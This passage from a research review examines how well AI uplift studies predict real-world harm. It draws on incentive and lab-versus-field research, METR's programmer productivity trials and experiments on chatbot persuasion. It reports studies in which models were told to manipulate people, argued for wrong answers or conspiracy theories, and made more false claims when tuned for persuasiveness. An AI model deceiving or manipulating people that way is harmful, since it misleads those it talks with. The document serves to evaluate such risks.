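This calculation applies a pattern found across different studies to two arms of one study, which is a considerable leap. Part of the pattern may also be an artifact. When a sample happens to give unusually high hypothetical answers, both its stated value and its ratio go up, even if price has no effect on honesty. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a much weaker relationship, with the ratio rising by only about 0.02% for each extra dollar of the product's value. The valuation research therefore shows that hypothetical levels are unreliable, but not whether that unreliability differs between an AI arm and a control arm. Measuring that difference, the stakes interaction, would require a study that varies both the message and whether the payment is real.

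The evidence on levels matters when someone uses an uplift study to forecast the amount of harm. If 30% of participants say they would send money to a stranger after talking with a chatbot, it would be a mistake to multiply that share by the number of chatbot users to estimate the number of victims. Halving the share first would not be safe either, because the typical correction is less than a factor of two, a few are far larger, and almost none of these experiments involved deception.

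### Incentives, effort and error

Trials of weapons-related skills measure what people can do, so experiments that pay people for performing well are more relevant. In 1999 the economists Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments in which participants could earn nothing, a little or a lot depending on their results. The most common finding was that payment had no effect on average performance, although it usually made performance less variable. Payment often did improve performance in judgment tasks where trying harder produces better answers. It also made people less generous and less willing to take risks, which fits the view that some behavior under hypothetical stakes is an attempt to look good.

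The reduced variability could matter for uplift even when the average stays the same. An attack succeeds when someone's ability exceeds a threshold, so the success rate depends on the spread of ability as well as the average. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, about 7% of people score above 80. If the standard deviation falls to 10, only about 0.1% do. A trial that reports only average scores would not show this change.

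Camerer and Hogarth compared thinking to factory production, with effort as the labor and knowledge and skills as the capital. Extra effort achieves little without the relevant knowledge. Someone who has never learned statistics, for example, will not work out the correct method during an experiment, however much money is on offer. Access to an AI system might be thought of as borrowed capital. If AI makes effort more productive instead of replacing it, real stakes could improve performance only a little in the control arm, where people lack the knowledge to turn extra effort into success, and much more in the AI arm.

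Enke and colleagues ran a strong test of whether low pay explains poor reasoning. Their experiment in Nairobi had 1,236 participants and three levels of payment: nothing, a normal laboratory amount, and an amount 100 times as large, worth more than a month's income. The tasks covered four well-known errors, including ignoring background rates when judging probabilities and letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The very large payments made students work longer but improved their accuracy little or not at all. For these errors, the result mostly contradicts the common objection that people in laboratory studies would think properly if enough money were at stake.

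Stakes may matter more for attackers than they did for these students. The students had short problems in which the difficulty was seeing the right approach, and those who missed it couldn't ask a friend or come back the next day. Someone who spends months on a fraud or a laboratory project can do both, and real stakes plausibly determine whether they make the effort.

### Real and imagined harm

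Attackers have to be willing to hurt somebody, and payment experiments don't test this. In 2012, the neuroscientist Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people a choice between keeping money and sparing another person painful electric shocks. People who only imagined the situation mostly said they would protect the other person. People who faced the choice for real kept much more of the money. In a second experiment, the researchers gradually added detail to the imaginary version, and the answers moved closer to real behavior. Some of the original gap therefore came from the scenario's lack of detail, not only from its being imaginary.

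In 2018, Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets adapted the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, into an experiment with mice. Participants saw five mice that were about to receive an electric shock and could press a button to send it to a single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. About a sixth of them didn't press the button, whereas about a third of the people given the same dilemma hypothetically said they wouldn't. The participants' answers to traditional dilemmas about human lives did not predict who would press the button.

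In a published reply, Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene objected that Bostyn and his colleagues had overlooked earlier evidence linking dilemma answers to real conduct. They also argued that trolley dilemmas are mainly meant to reveal how people think about moral conflicts, not to forecast what anyone will do. The second point is fair, but it implies that a researcher who wants a forecast needs a better method. Deciding whether to shock mice differs from deciding whether to kill people in more ways than being real, which makes the failed prediction less striking. The comparison between the real and imaginary mice is cleaner because both groups faced the same dilemma.

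In both experiments, people were more willing to cause harm than hypothetical answers suggested, although for different reasons. FeldmanHall's participants gained money by letting someone suffer, while Bostyn's were trying to reduce the total suffering. The results are relevant to how many people would attempt harm, but neither experiment included an AI system or measured how competently anyone carried out a harmful act. If a survey asked people whether they would use a chatbot to defraud a stranger, most would presumably say no, and these results suggest that their answers would poorly predict how many would try it when real money was available.

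### Payment in studies of people using AI

A few researchers have examined incentives in experiments where people work with an AI system. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, had people answer exam questions both alone and with a chatbot. They ran two pilots before the main study. In the first, 100 people received only a flat fee. In the second, which covered only mathematics, 60 people could also earn 10 cents for each correct answer. The second pilot allowed 27 comparisons, one for each combination of three question sets, three AI models and three ways of answering (alone, with the chatbot from the start, or with the chatbot after a first attempt alone).

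Accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of the 27 comparisons and improved by about 3 percentage points overall. Conversations with the chatbot were also slightly longer. If the bonus had no effect, accuracy would be higher with it in at least 19 of 27 independent comparisons only about 3% of the time, but these comparisons are not independent because the same people contributed to several of them. Chang and colleagues also ran the pilots one after the other instead of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

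The researchers checked whether the bonus would tempt people to cheat by looking up answers elsewhere, and found no sign that it did. When people changed a wrong answer to a right one after using the chatbot, the new answer matched the chatbot's in 63 of 66 cases. The researchers concluded that their results were not very sensitive to the bonus, and kept it for the main study.

That conclusion concerns accuracy, and the pilots do not show how the bonus, which could not exceed $1.30, affected uplift. A rough calculation gives the possible range. Nine of the 27 comparisons involved people working alone and 18 involved people using a chatbot. If the 3 points are a simple average and the bonus lowered accuracy in neither group overall, its effect on uplift could range from a 9-point decrease, if all the improvement was among people working alone, to a 4.5-point increase, if it was all among people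 using a chatbot. In the main study, people answered 41% of the high school mathematics questions correctly alone and 70% to 73% with GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models. An error of 9 points would not reverse an uplift of about 30 points, but it could hide or create many smaller effects.

Most studies of how people make decisions with AI help do not examine whether incentives affected their results. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on such decisions, all of which had recruited paid workers online. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results, and 8 did not mention incentives. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts. In 36 of the papers, they gave a purpose for the incentives, usually to make the experiment more realistic. One typical scheme paid 5 cents for a correct prediction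 and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one.

The few studies that varied the payment got different results. One found that rewards changed how much people relied on AI advice they should have rejected. Another found that the amount at stake had no effect on people's trust in a model, within the small range it tested. The tasks and outcomes differed too much for Kaur and colleagues to draw a general rule. They also point out that paid online workers may be motivated by the money itself rather than by the stakes it is supposed to represent. A worker might check an AI system's medical advice carefully to earn 5 cents, without feeling the responsibility of a doctor whose patient could die.

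## How well laboratory effects hold up in the field

When people leave a study, the stakes become real, but they also choose their own tasks, take as long as they like, and are no longer recorded. Researchers can measure the combined effect of these changes by running similar experiments in the laboratory and in the field, where the behavior normally happens. Economists and psychologists have made many such comparisons on other topics, and their results give a rough idea of how far to trust an uplift study that has no field counterpart.

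### Levitt and List against Camerer

The economists Steven Levitt and John List set off a long dispute over whether people behave in the laboratory as they do elsewhere. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, modeled a choice as having a moral side and a financial side:

U(a,v,n,s) = M(a,v,n,s) + W(a,v)

U is the overall value a person gets from action a. W is the financial part, which depends on the money at stake, v. M is the moral part, which also depends on the social norms that apply, n, and on how closely others are watching, s.

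Levitt and List argued that laboratories distort behavior in several ways at once. Participants know that researchers are watching, which encourages them to behave well. They play for small sums, and they are volunteers doing tasks that somebody else picked. According to Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, their model predicts that people will give money more weight relative to morality as the stakes rise, so experiments with small sums may overstate how generous people are.

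This model doesn't fit harm uplift studies well. A volunteer who writes a mock attack plan has little to gain and nothing to feel guilty about, so M and W are both close to zero, whereas either could be very large for a real attacker. The model also describes what people choose to do, not how well they do it. It gives reason to suspect that volunteers behave differently from attackers, but it doesn't predict whether a study will overstate or understate uplift.

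Colin Camerer replied in 2011 that most experiments test a general principle and don't need to resemble any particular place. He added that small payments, student volunteers and close observation are common practices that an experimenter can change. Among studies that deliberately matched a laboratory task to a field setting, he found no replicated case in which the main result failed to carry over. In one of his examples, fishermen in Brazil who cooperated more in a laboratory game also used shrimp traps with larger holes, which let young shrimp escape.

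The best-known counterexample is List's own study of sports card dealers. In a laboratory-style experiment, dealers rewarded generous offers with better cards, but in the actual market, dealers with little reputation to protect mostly did not. Camerer reanalyzed the data and argued that the difference was statistically weak. Al-Ubaydli and List replied in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that economists had run too few experiments bridging the laboratory and natural settings to draw strong conclusions.

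Camerer's first argument doesn't help uplift research, because developers use the results to decide whether to release a particular product to particular people. His second helps a little, because researchers can raise the prize or extend the deadline, though they can't add the threat of prison. His third supports matching the study closely to the field setting, which uplift researchers can do for some tasks but not others.

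### How closely the results agree

In 1999 Craig Anderson and his colleagues compared laboratory and field results on 38 topics, including aggression, helping and memory. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.73, where 1 would mean that laboratory effects predict field effects perfectly. Their paper, *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, concluded that laboratory research had generally discovered truths. In 2012 Gregory Mitchell repeated the analysis with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*. The overall correlation was almost the same, 0.71 after he removed one extreme case, but results differed greatly between areas of psychology.

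| Area of psychology | Comparisons | Correlation of laboratory and field effects | Effects that changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial-organizational (workplace) | 72 | 0.89 | 2 of 71 |
| Personality | 22 | 0.83 | 1 of 22 |
| Social | 80 | 0.53 | 21 of 80 |
| All areas | 216 | 0.71 | 30 of 215 |

Effects changed direction between the laboratory and the field in 14% of all comparisons and 26% of those from social psychology. An effect changes direction if, for example, something that makes people more helpful in the laboratory makes them less helpful outside it. Some of the correlations are also fragile, since including the single extreme case lowers the figure for social psychology from 0.53 to 0.29. Developmental psychology had a strongly negative correlation, but Jarrett (2012) points out in *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?* that it rested on three comparisons,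 too few for a fair verdict.

Laboratory and field effects can be highly correlated even when the laboratory magnitudes are badly wrong. Suppose four treatments have effects of 10, 20, 30 and 40 points in the laboratory and 2, 4, 6 and 8 points in the field. The correlation is 1, although every laboratory effect is five times too large. A correlation measures whether the treatments with bigger effects in one setting also have bigger effects in the other, so it doesn't change when every laboratory effect is exaggerated by the same factor.

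A different problem with Mitchell's data is that individual pairs of laboratory and field effects differed a lot, although laboratory effects were hardly larger on average. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average effect was 0.17 in both settings, and the standard deviation of the difference between them was 0.18. In two equally large groups with an overall success rate of 50%, an effect of 0.17 is a gap of 17 percentage points. If the differences follow a bell curve, a treatment with that effect in the laboratory could easily have an effect anywhere from about −2 to 34 points in the field. Some of this spread is ordinary sampling error, so the true effects probably agree better than the measured ones. Still, an uplift study with the same accuracy could be useful for ranking two AI models but nearly useless for deciding whether one of them exceeds a threshold.

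In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggests that workplace psychology did so well because its researchers often copy real settings (mundane realism), while social psychologists try to recreate the right thoughts and feelings (psychological realism). Workplace researchers also studied larger effects, which transferred better in the data as a whole. But effect size is only part of the explanation, because even among small effects the correlation was 0.53 for workplace psychology and 0.30 for social psychology.

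Aggression is the closest of Mitchell's topics to harm uplift, because researchers can't let participants hurt one another and have to use substitutes. The correlation between laboratory and field effects for aggression was between 0.63 and 0.68, depending on how he classified the studies. Mitchell suspects that decades of criticism led aggression researchers to design experiments that would withstand that criticism.

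*Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (2014), a review by Alexander Coppock and Donald Green, is somewhat more encouraging. They reanalyzed parallel laboratory and field experiments and found a rank correlation of 0.73. They warn that this figure may be distorted because researchers chose the pairs ad hoc. The same caution applies to Mitchell. The topics studied in both settings may be the ones where a laboratory version was easy to build, which is true of few topics in harm research.

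### Why effects shrink outside academic studies

Some effects shrink in the field because the original estimates were too high. The clearest evidence concerns nudges, which are small changes in presentation, such as a reworded letter or a reminder, that steer people without restricting their options. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials published in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points (about 33% of the starting level) in the journal trials, but by only 1.4 points (8%) in the government trials.

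They attribute about 70% of the gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 missing points, to selective publication made worse by low statistical power (a study's chance of detecting a real effect). Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For example, the academic trials more often approached people in person, while the government units relied more on letters, probably because of institutional constraints. Academic involvement in a trial made no difference.

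The inflation in published estimates can't be divided between selective publication and low power, because each inflates them mostly in combination with the other. Suppose that a nudge's true effect is 2 points and that journals publish only positive, statistically significant results. A small trial with a standard error of 4 points reaches significance only if its estimate is at least about 8, so the only small trials published are those that greatly overestimate the effect by chance, and their average estimate is 9.6 points. A large trial with a standard error of half a point reaches significance with an estimate of only about 1, so nearly all large trials are published, and their average estimate is almost exactly 2.

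Uplift studies are small enough for selective publication to matter. The median sample size in Paskov and colleagues' interviews was 110 participants. If a study of that size splits participants evenly between two arms and about half of them succeed, the arms' success rates must differ by about 19 percentage points to be statistically significant. A study that finds "no significant uplift" may therefore have missed an uplift of 10 or 15 points. The direction of any selection is harder to guess than it is for nudges, because academics have reason to publicize large effects, whereas a company that wants to release a model has reason to publicize a small one.

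Omar Al-Ubaydli, List and Dana Suskind (2017) developed a more general account of why promising results weaken when governments adopt programs widely. The causes they distinguish are false positives, unrepresentative participants and unrepresentative situations. False positives can be common. If researchers test 100 ideas of which 10 work, studies with 80% power will detect 8 of them on average. At the usual 5% error rate, the studies will also produce an average of 4.5 false positives among the other 90, so more than a third of the positive results will be wrong. If every positive result has to be confirmed by a second independent study, the share of wrong results falls to about 3%.

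Expansion itself can also change the situation. A state that shrinks all its school classes at once may run out of the good teachers that a trial could hire. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) describes how early enthusiasm for nudges in behavioral policy gave way to inconsistent results and smaller effects at scale. In fraud, the first users of an AI tool might do well until banks and potential victims learned to recognize its work. But scale might also help attackers, who can pass on the methods that worked. Uplift researchers mostly lack the kind of field data that nudge researchers have to settle such questions.

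### Experienced programmers on their own projects

The most informative field experiment on AI uplift concerns programming. In earlier experiments, researchers chose the programmers' task. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, assigned one complex task to 96 Google engineers and estimated that AI features cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. They cautioned that the effect might not apply more broadly. In another experiment, programmers writing a very basic web server finished 56% faster with AI.

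METR studied how AI affects programmers' ordinary work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. Because the tasks were already listed, access to AI couldn't affect their choice or size. The developers earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens and submitted their work for the project's normal review. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

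The outcome was the percentage change in average task time when AI was allowed, adjusted for difficulty. Before the work began, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI.

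The screen recordings suggest that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI system's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: overoptimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and complexity, unreliable AI output, and the system's lack of unwritten knowledge about the projects. They found evidence against several suspected flaws in the experiment, including cheating and an unfamiliar editor. The evidence on ten other explanations was unclear.

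The studies that found programmers 56% faster and 19% slower with AI also differed in their programmers, tasks and AI tools, so nobody can say how much of the contrast comes from real stakes. Familiarity seems to have mattered, since the slowdown was greater on tasks that the developers knew well. A novice attacker would presumably be more like a programmer in an unfamiliar project, where Becker and colleagues think AI could help a great deal.

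The developers used a tool that slowed them down even though their work had real consequences, and they didn't notice the slowdown. Attackers could make the same mistake, so researchers shouldn't assume that a motivated person will use AI only where it helps. They also shouldn't measure uplift by asking participants whether the AI system was useful.

### The follow-up and newer models

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the results pointed toward a speedup but were unreliable. METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

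The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six of them take nine hours each and the other four take two, saving 38% overall. If the developer withholds those four, the trial measures a saving of only 10%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. It had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which likely discouraged people further, and it had trouble measuring hours when developers worked on something else while AI agents ran.

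Reluctance to work without AI could bias harm uplift studies in either direction. If heavy AI users refuse to join because they might land in the control arm, the study loses the people whom AI helps most and understates uplift. If they join, land in the control arm and then stop trying, the study overstates it. One developer in METR's experiment completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be "AI-disallowed".

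METR has since tried other ways to track newer models. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all worked on speeding up the same program for training an AI model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Nobody has to give up AI in this design, which removes the main reason for refusing. But it measures the gain from one model to the next rather than the gain over having no AI, and the researchers again chose the task.

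| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | AI allowed or not, own tasks | 19% more time |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | AI allowed or not, own tasks | 18% less time, probably an underestimate |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | AI allowed or not, own tasks | 4% less time, probably an underestimate |
| 2026 pilot | Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, set task | 45% less time with Fable 5 |

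Evidence without random assignment suggests that current AI systems speed up technical work considerably. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimates were that AI made their work 3 times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR (2026) also used a language model to judge transcripts of its staff's coding sessions, and estimated that AI cut the time seven employees spent on the tasks where they used it by factors of about 1.5 to 13.

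Anthropic stated that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate how much their total output had grown. If coding used to take half of their time and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic model implies that total output grew by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the estimate would be lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose or people use it to write code they hardly need.

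METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied a whole company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration.

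The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how today's systems affect programmers, but it is still good evidence that results from set tasks and confident forecasts can both be wrong about the direction of an effect. There is no equally good estimate of the current effect, partly because many programmers now find AI too useful to work without.

### Which conditions favor a good match

In Mitchell's data, large laboratory effects held up best in the field. Only 2.6% of them changed direction, compared with 22.7% of small ones. This is partly because a small effect doesn't have to move far to cross zero. A study that finds a very large uplift is therefore probably right about the direction, even if the true size is different, but a study that finds almost none is a weak basis for deciding that AI won't help attackers.

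Laboratory effects also seem to hold up better when the study's task resembles the real one, and harm studies vary widely in how close that resemblance is. Phishing tests in workplaces and field trials of political persuasion reach people during their normal lives, so they have some of the strengths of workplace psychology. Biology tests that end with a written answer leave out the laboratory work that an attacker would have to do. METR's trial suggests that this kind of omission can be serious, because much of the AI system's difficulty came from lacking knowledge of the project that nobody had written down.

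The government nudge trials had very large samples, and DellaVigna and Linos could include every trial that the two units had run. Harm researchers could at least publish all their results, but few could recruit thousands of people for a laboratory trial. Weapons studies cannot recruit their target population, whereas the nudge units tested their letters on the public that would go on receiving them, and METR studied the developers whose productivity it wanted to measure.

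Expert judgment can fill some of these gaps if the experts have had a chance to learn from their mistakes. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the results of the government trials, and most of them overestimated the effects. People who designed nudges for a living were almost exactly right, perhaps because they had seen the measured results of many earlier nudges. The developers in METR's first trial were experienced programmers but had never measured their own work with and without AI, and they thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down. Experts who estimate how much a chatbot would help a terrorist are in the same position as the developers, because they almost never find out whether they were right.

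## Experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers can test persuasion more directly than most AI harms, because they can let a chatbot argue with someone and measure whether that person's opinion changes, whereas they can't let volunteers build a weapon. Persuasion experiments are therefore much larger than most uplift studies, and some include real petitions and real money. However, participants usually lose nothing by agreeing with the chatbot, and the conversation happens only because a researcher paid for it.

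### The usual design and its results

Most participants are adults who take online surveys for a small fee. Each person rates their agreement with a statement, such as a policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then have to exchange at least a few typed messages with an AI system that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group chats about something unrelated or has no conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

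In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 changed opinions 41% and 52% more, respectively, than a 200-word message by the same model. One month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

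In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters in real elections to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her, and the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposing voters moved by about 10 points. The US effects may have been smaller because Americans already had firm opinions about their candidates.

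The best-known earlier result is from 2024, when Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Later experiments showed that chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so the technique doesn't depend on the chatbot's position being true.

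### Persuaders who try hard

These results compare AI persuasion with no persuasion. A propagandist without AI would still try to persuade people, so an estimate of uplift needs a control arm in which humans do the persuading. If those humans don't care about the outcome, the study will overstate the uplift from AI.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited several groups of human persuaders. Ordinary crowd workers could win £10. Winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. The debaters also chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Professional canvassers from a fundraising company earned £140 an hour. The table shows how far each group moved opinions and how much further the AI systems moved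 them.

| Human persuaders | Human effect | AI advantage | AI effect divided by human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 2.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points | 1.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points | 1.9 |

A study that used only crowd workers as the comparison group would have found almost twice as much uplift as one that used only the debaters. The groups differed in skill and preparation as well as pay, so the table can't isolate the effect of money, but it does show that a weak control arm can greatly exaggerate uplift without changing its sign.

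Poor motivation can also weaken the AI arm, because researchers usually test a range of models and instructions, whereas a real propagandist would look for the most persuasive combination. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that that combination would move opinions by 15.9 points, 69% more than the average condition. It would also make more false claims, which might deter a researcher or a reputable campaign but not a propagandist.

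The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much they write. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Because the advantage depends on long replies, it would be smaller with people who have no reason to read them.

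### Money for the people being persuaded

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered money to both the persuaders and their targets, so the targets also had something to lose. In their main experiment, 888 Americans took a ten-question quiz, either alone or while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders each won £10.

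People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude. People can therefore follow bad advice from an AI system even when good answers could earn them money. But the experiment had no unpaid group, so it can't show whether the money made them more careful. The stakes were also low, since the 708 quiz takers who had a persuader competed for 50 bonuses, worth an average of about 71 pence per person. Few people are also as strongly attached to a trivia answer as many are to a political party.

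*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made decisions that seemed to have consequences. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, while the control group read one-sided information cards. Participants could then give up part of a bonus to support a cause, stake it on their investment choice or exchange it for a supplement trial. The bonuses were worth roughly $1 to $3. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't learn this until the end.

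The table compares the cards with the condition in which the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. The figures for changing sides cover only people who initially leaned against the option that the cards or the model promoted, while those for committing money cover everyone.

| Topic | Changed sides, cards | Changed sides, AI | Committed money, cards | Committed money, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
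| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Finance | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Health | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

In all three areas, the AI system's effect on spending was smaller than its effect on opinions, and only the finance result was statistically clear. Changing sides and spending a bonus are different outcomes, so the smaller effect doesn't show that money made people resistant to persuasion. Someone can change their mind about a policy and still prefer to keep the $3. In the finance task, people staked the bonus on the allocation they had chosen, so the measure partly reflects their confidence in that choice.

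A better test of stakes would keep the decision the same and vary the money, as Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) did on a small scale in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They randomly assigned participants a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4 and let them donate any part of it to a campaigning organization. A conversation with a persuasive AI system raised donations by 8 pence on average, and by 12 pence among people given £2 or £4.

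If the four bonuses were equally common, the two larger ones averaged £3, and the extra 12 pence was 4% of that. The two smaller ones averaged 75 pence and must have produced about 4 extra pence, or roughly 5%. By this rough calculation, the AI system's effect grew in pence as the stakes rose but stayed about the same as a share of the money available. This is one of the few results that bear directly on whether the effect depends on the stakes, but it covers only sums up to £4 and gives no reason to expect the AI system to shift the same share of somebody's savings.

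### Attention, checking and guesswork

Participants are also paid for their attention. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with the chatbot, and Liu and colleagues made quiz takers with a persuader spend at least two minutes on each question. Outside a study, people can close the window after one sentence. In the 2025 political experiments, participants could stop after two exchanges but averaged seven, over about nine minutes. However, they had signed up for a paid task and set aside time for it, so the length of their conversations is weak evidence of how many people would start one unprompted.

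Both teams also limited participants' ability to check information elsewhere. Liu and colleagues banned web searches, and Akbulut and colleagues prohibited participants from leaving the browser window, so that nobody would discover the charities were invented. These rules make the experiments easier to interpret, but they remove one of the main ways real stakes could protect people. Someone about to invest their savings can look up the fund or call a relative. A larger bonus would probably not have revealed this effect, because participants weren't allowed to check.

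Outside checking matters because people seem poor at spotting false claims during a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human experts and found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer to please them, which psychologists call a demand effect. In a persuasion study, this is easy to guess because the chatbot argues for one side for several minutes before the same question appears again. A participant might move their answer 10 points on a slider out of politeness.

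In 2019 the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five survey experiments and told some participants the hypothesis, to test whether those participants would change their answers to support it. Their answers did not shift that way, even when some could earn money by answering as the researchers expected. In 11 standard economic tasks, Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth (2018) told some participants that they expected a high response and others that they expected a low one. Average responses moved by about 0.13 standard deviations.

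If opinion ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a demand effect of that size would be about 4 points. That is as large as the effect of the pro-Harris chatbot on Trump voters, but only about a third of the largest effects in the British experiments. The comparison is loose because people feel less social pressure from a written hint than from a chatbot that answers every objection. Demand effects should matter less when researchers compare an AI persuader with a human one, since participants in both groups can guess the study's purpose equally well.

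### Opinions, petitions and donations

Politeness is a less convincing explanation when people have to act. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to consider real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, farm animals and child poverty. To sign, participants had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization. A conversation with a persuasive AI system raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

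The systems that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, only correlations of at least about 0.5 in the first study and 0.7 in the second would have been statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could exist. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, which is more telling than the correlations.

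Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that opinions and actions change in different people. The AI systems changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mostly among those who did. Supporters have little room to move on an opinion scale but may never have signed anything. A safety test that measured only opinions would therefore miss an AI system's ability to mobilize people who already agreed with it, such as sympathizers of an extremist group, and might rank two models in the wrong order.

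AI also outperformed professionals at raising money. After a conversation about Save the Children with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers were a demanding comparison because their company had spent seven years raising money for the charity. However, they may be less comfortable with text chat than with talking to people on the street.

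These actions are real, but they require little sacrifice. Signing a petition takes a minute, and a donated bonus is money the participant didn't have that morning. Joining a violent movement or giving up a medical treatment is different, because people would have strong reasons to hesitate.

### Fading effects and rival messages

An opinion that changes today matters for an election only if it lasts until election day. The main follow-ups give very different answers.

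| Subject of the conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the original effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| British political issues, 2025 experiments | 1 month | 36–42% |
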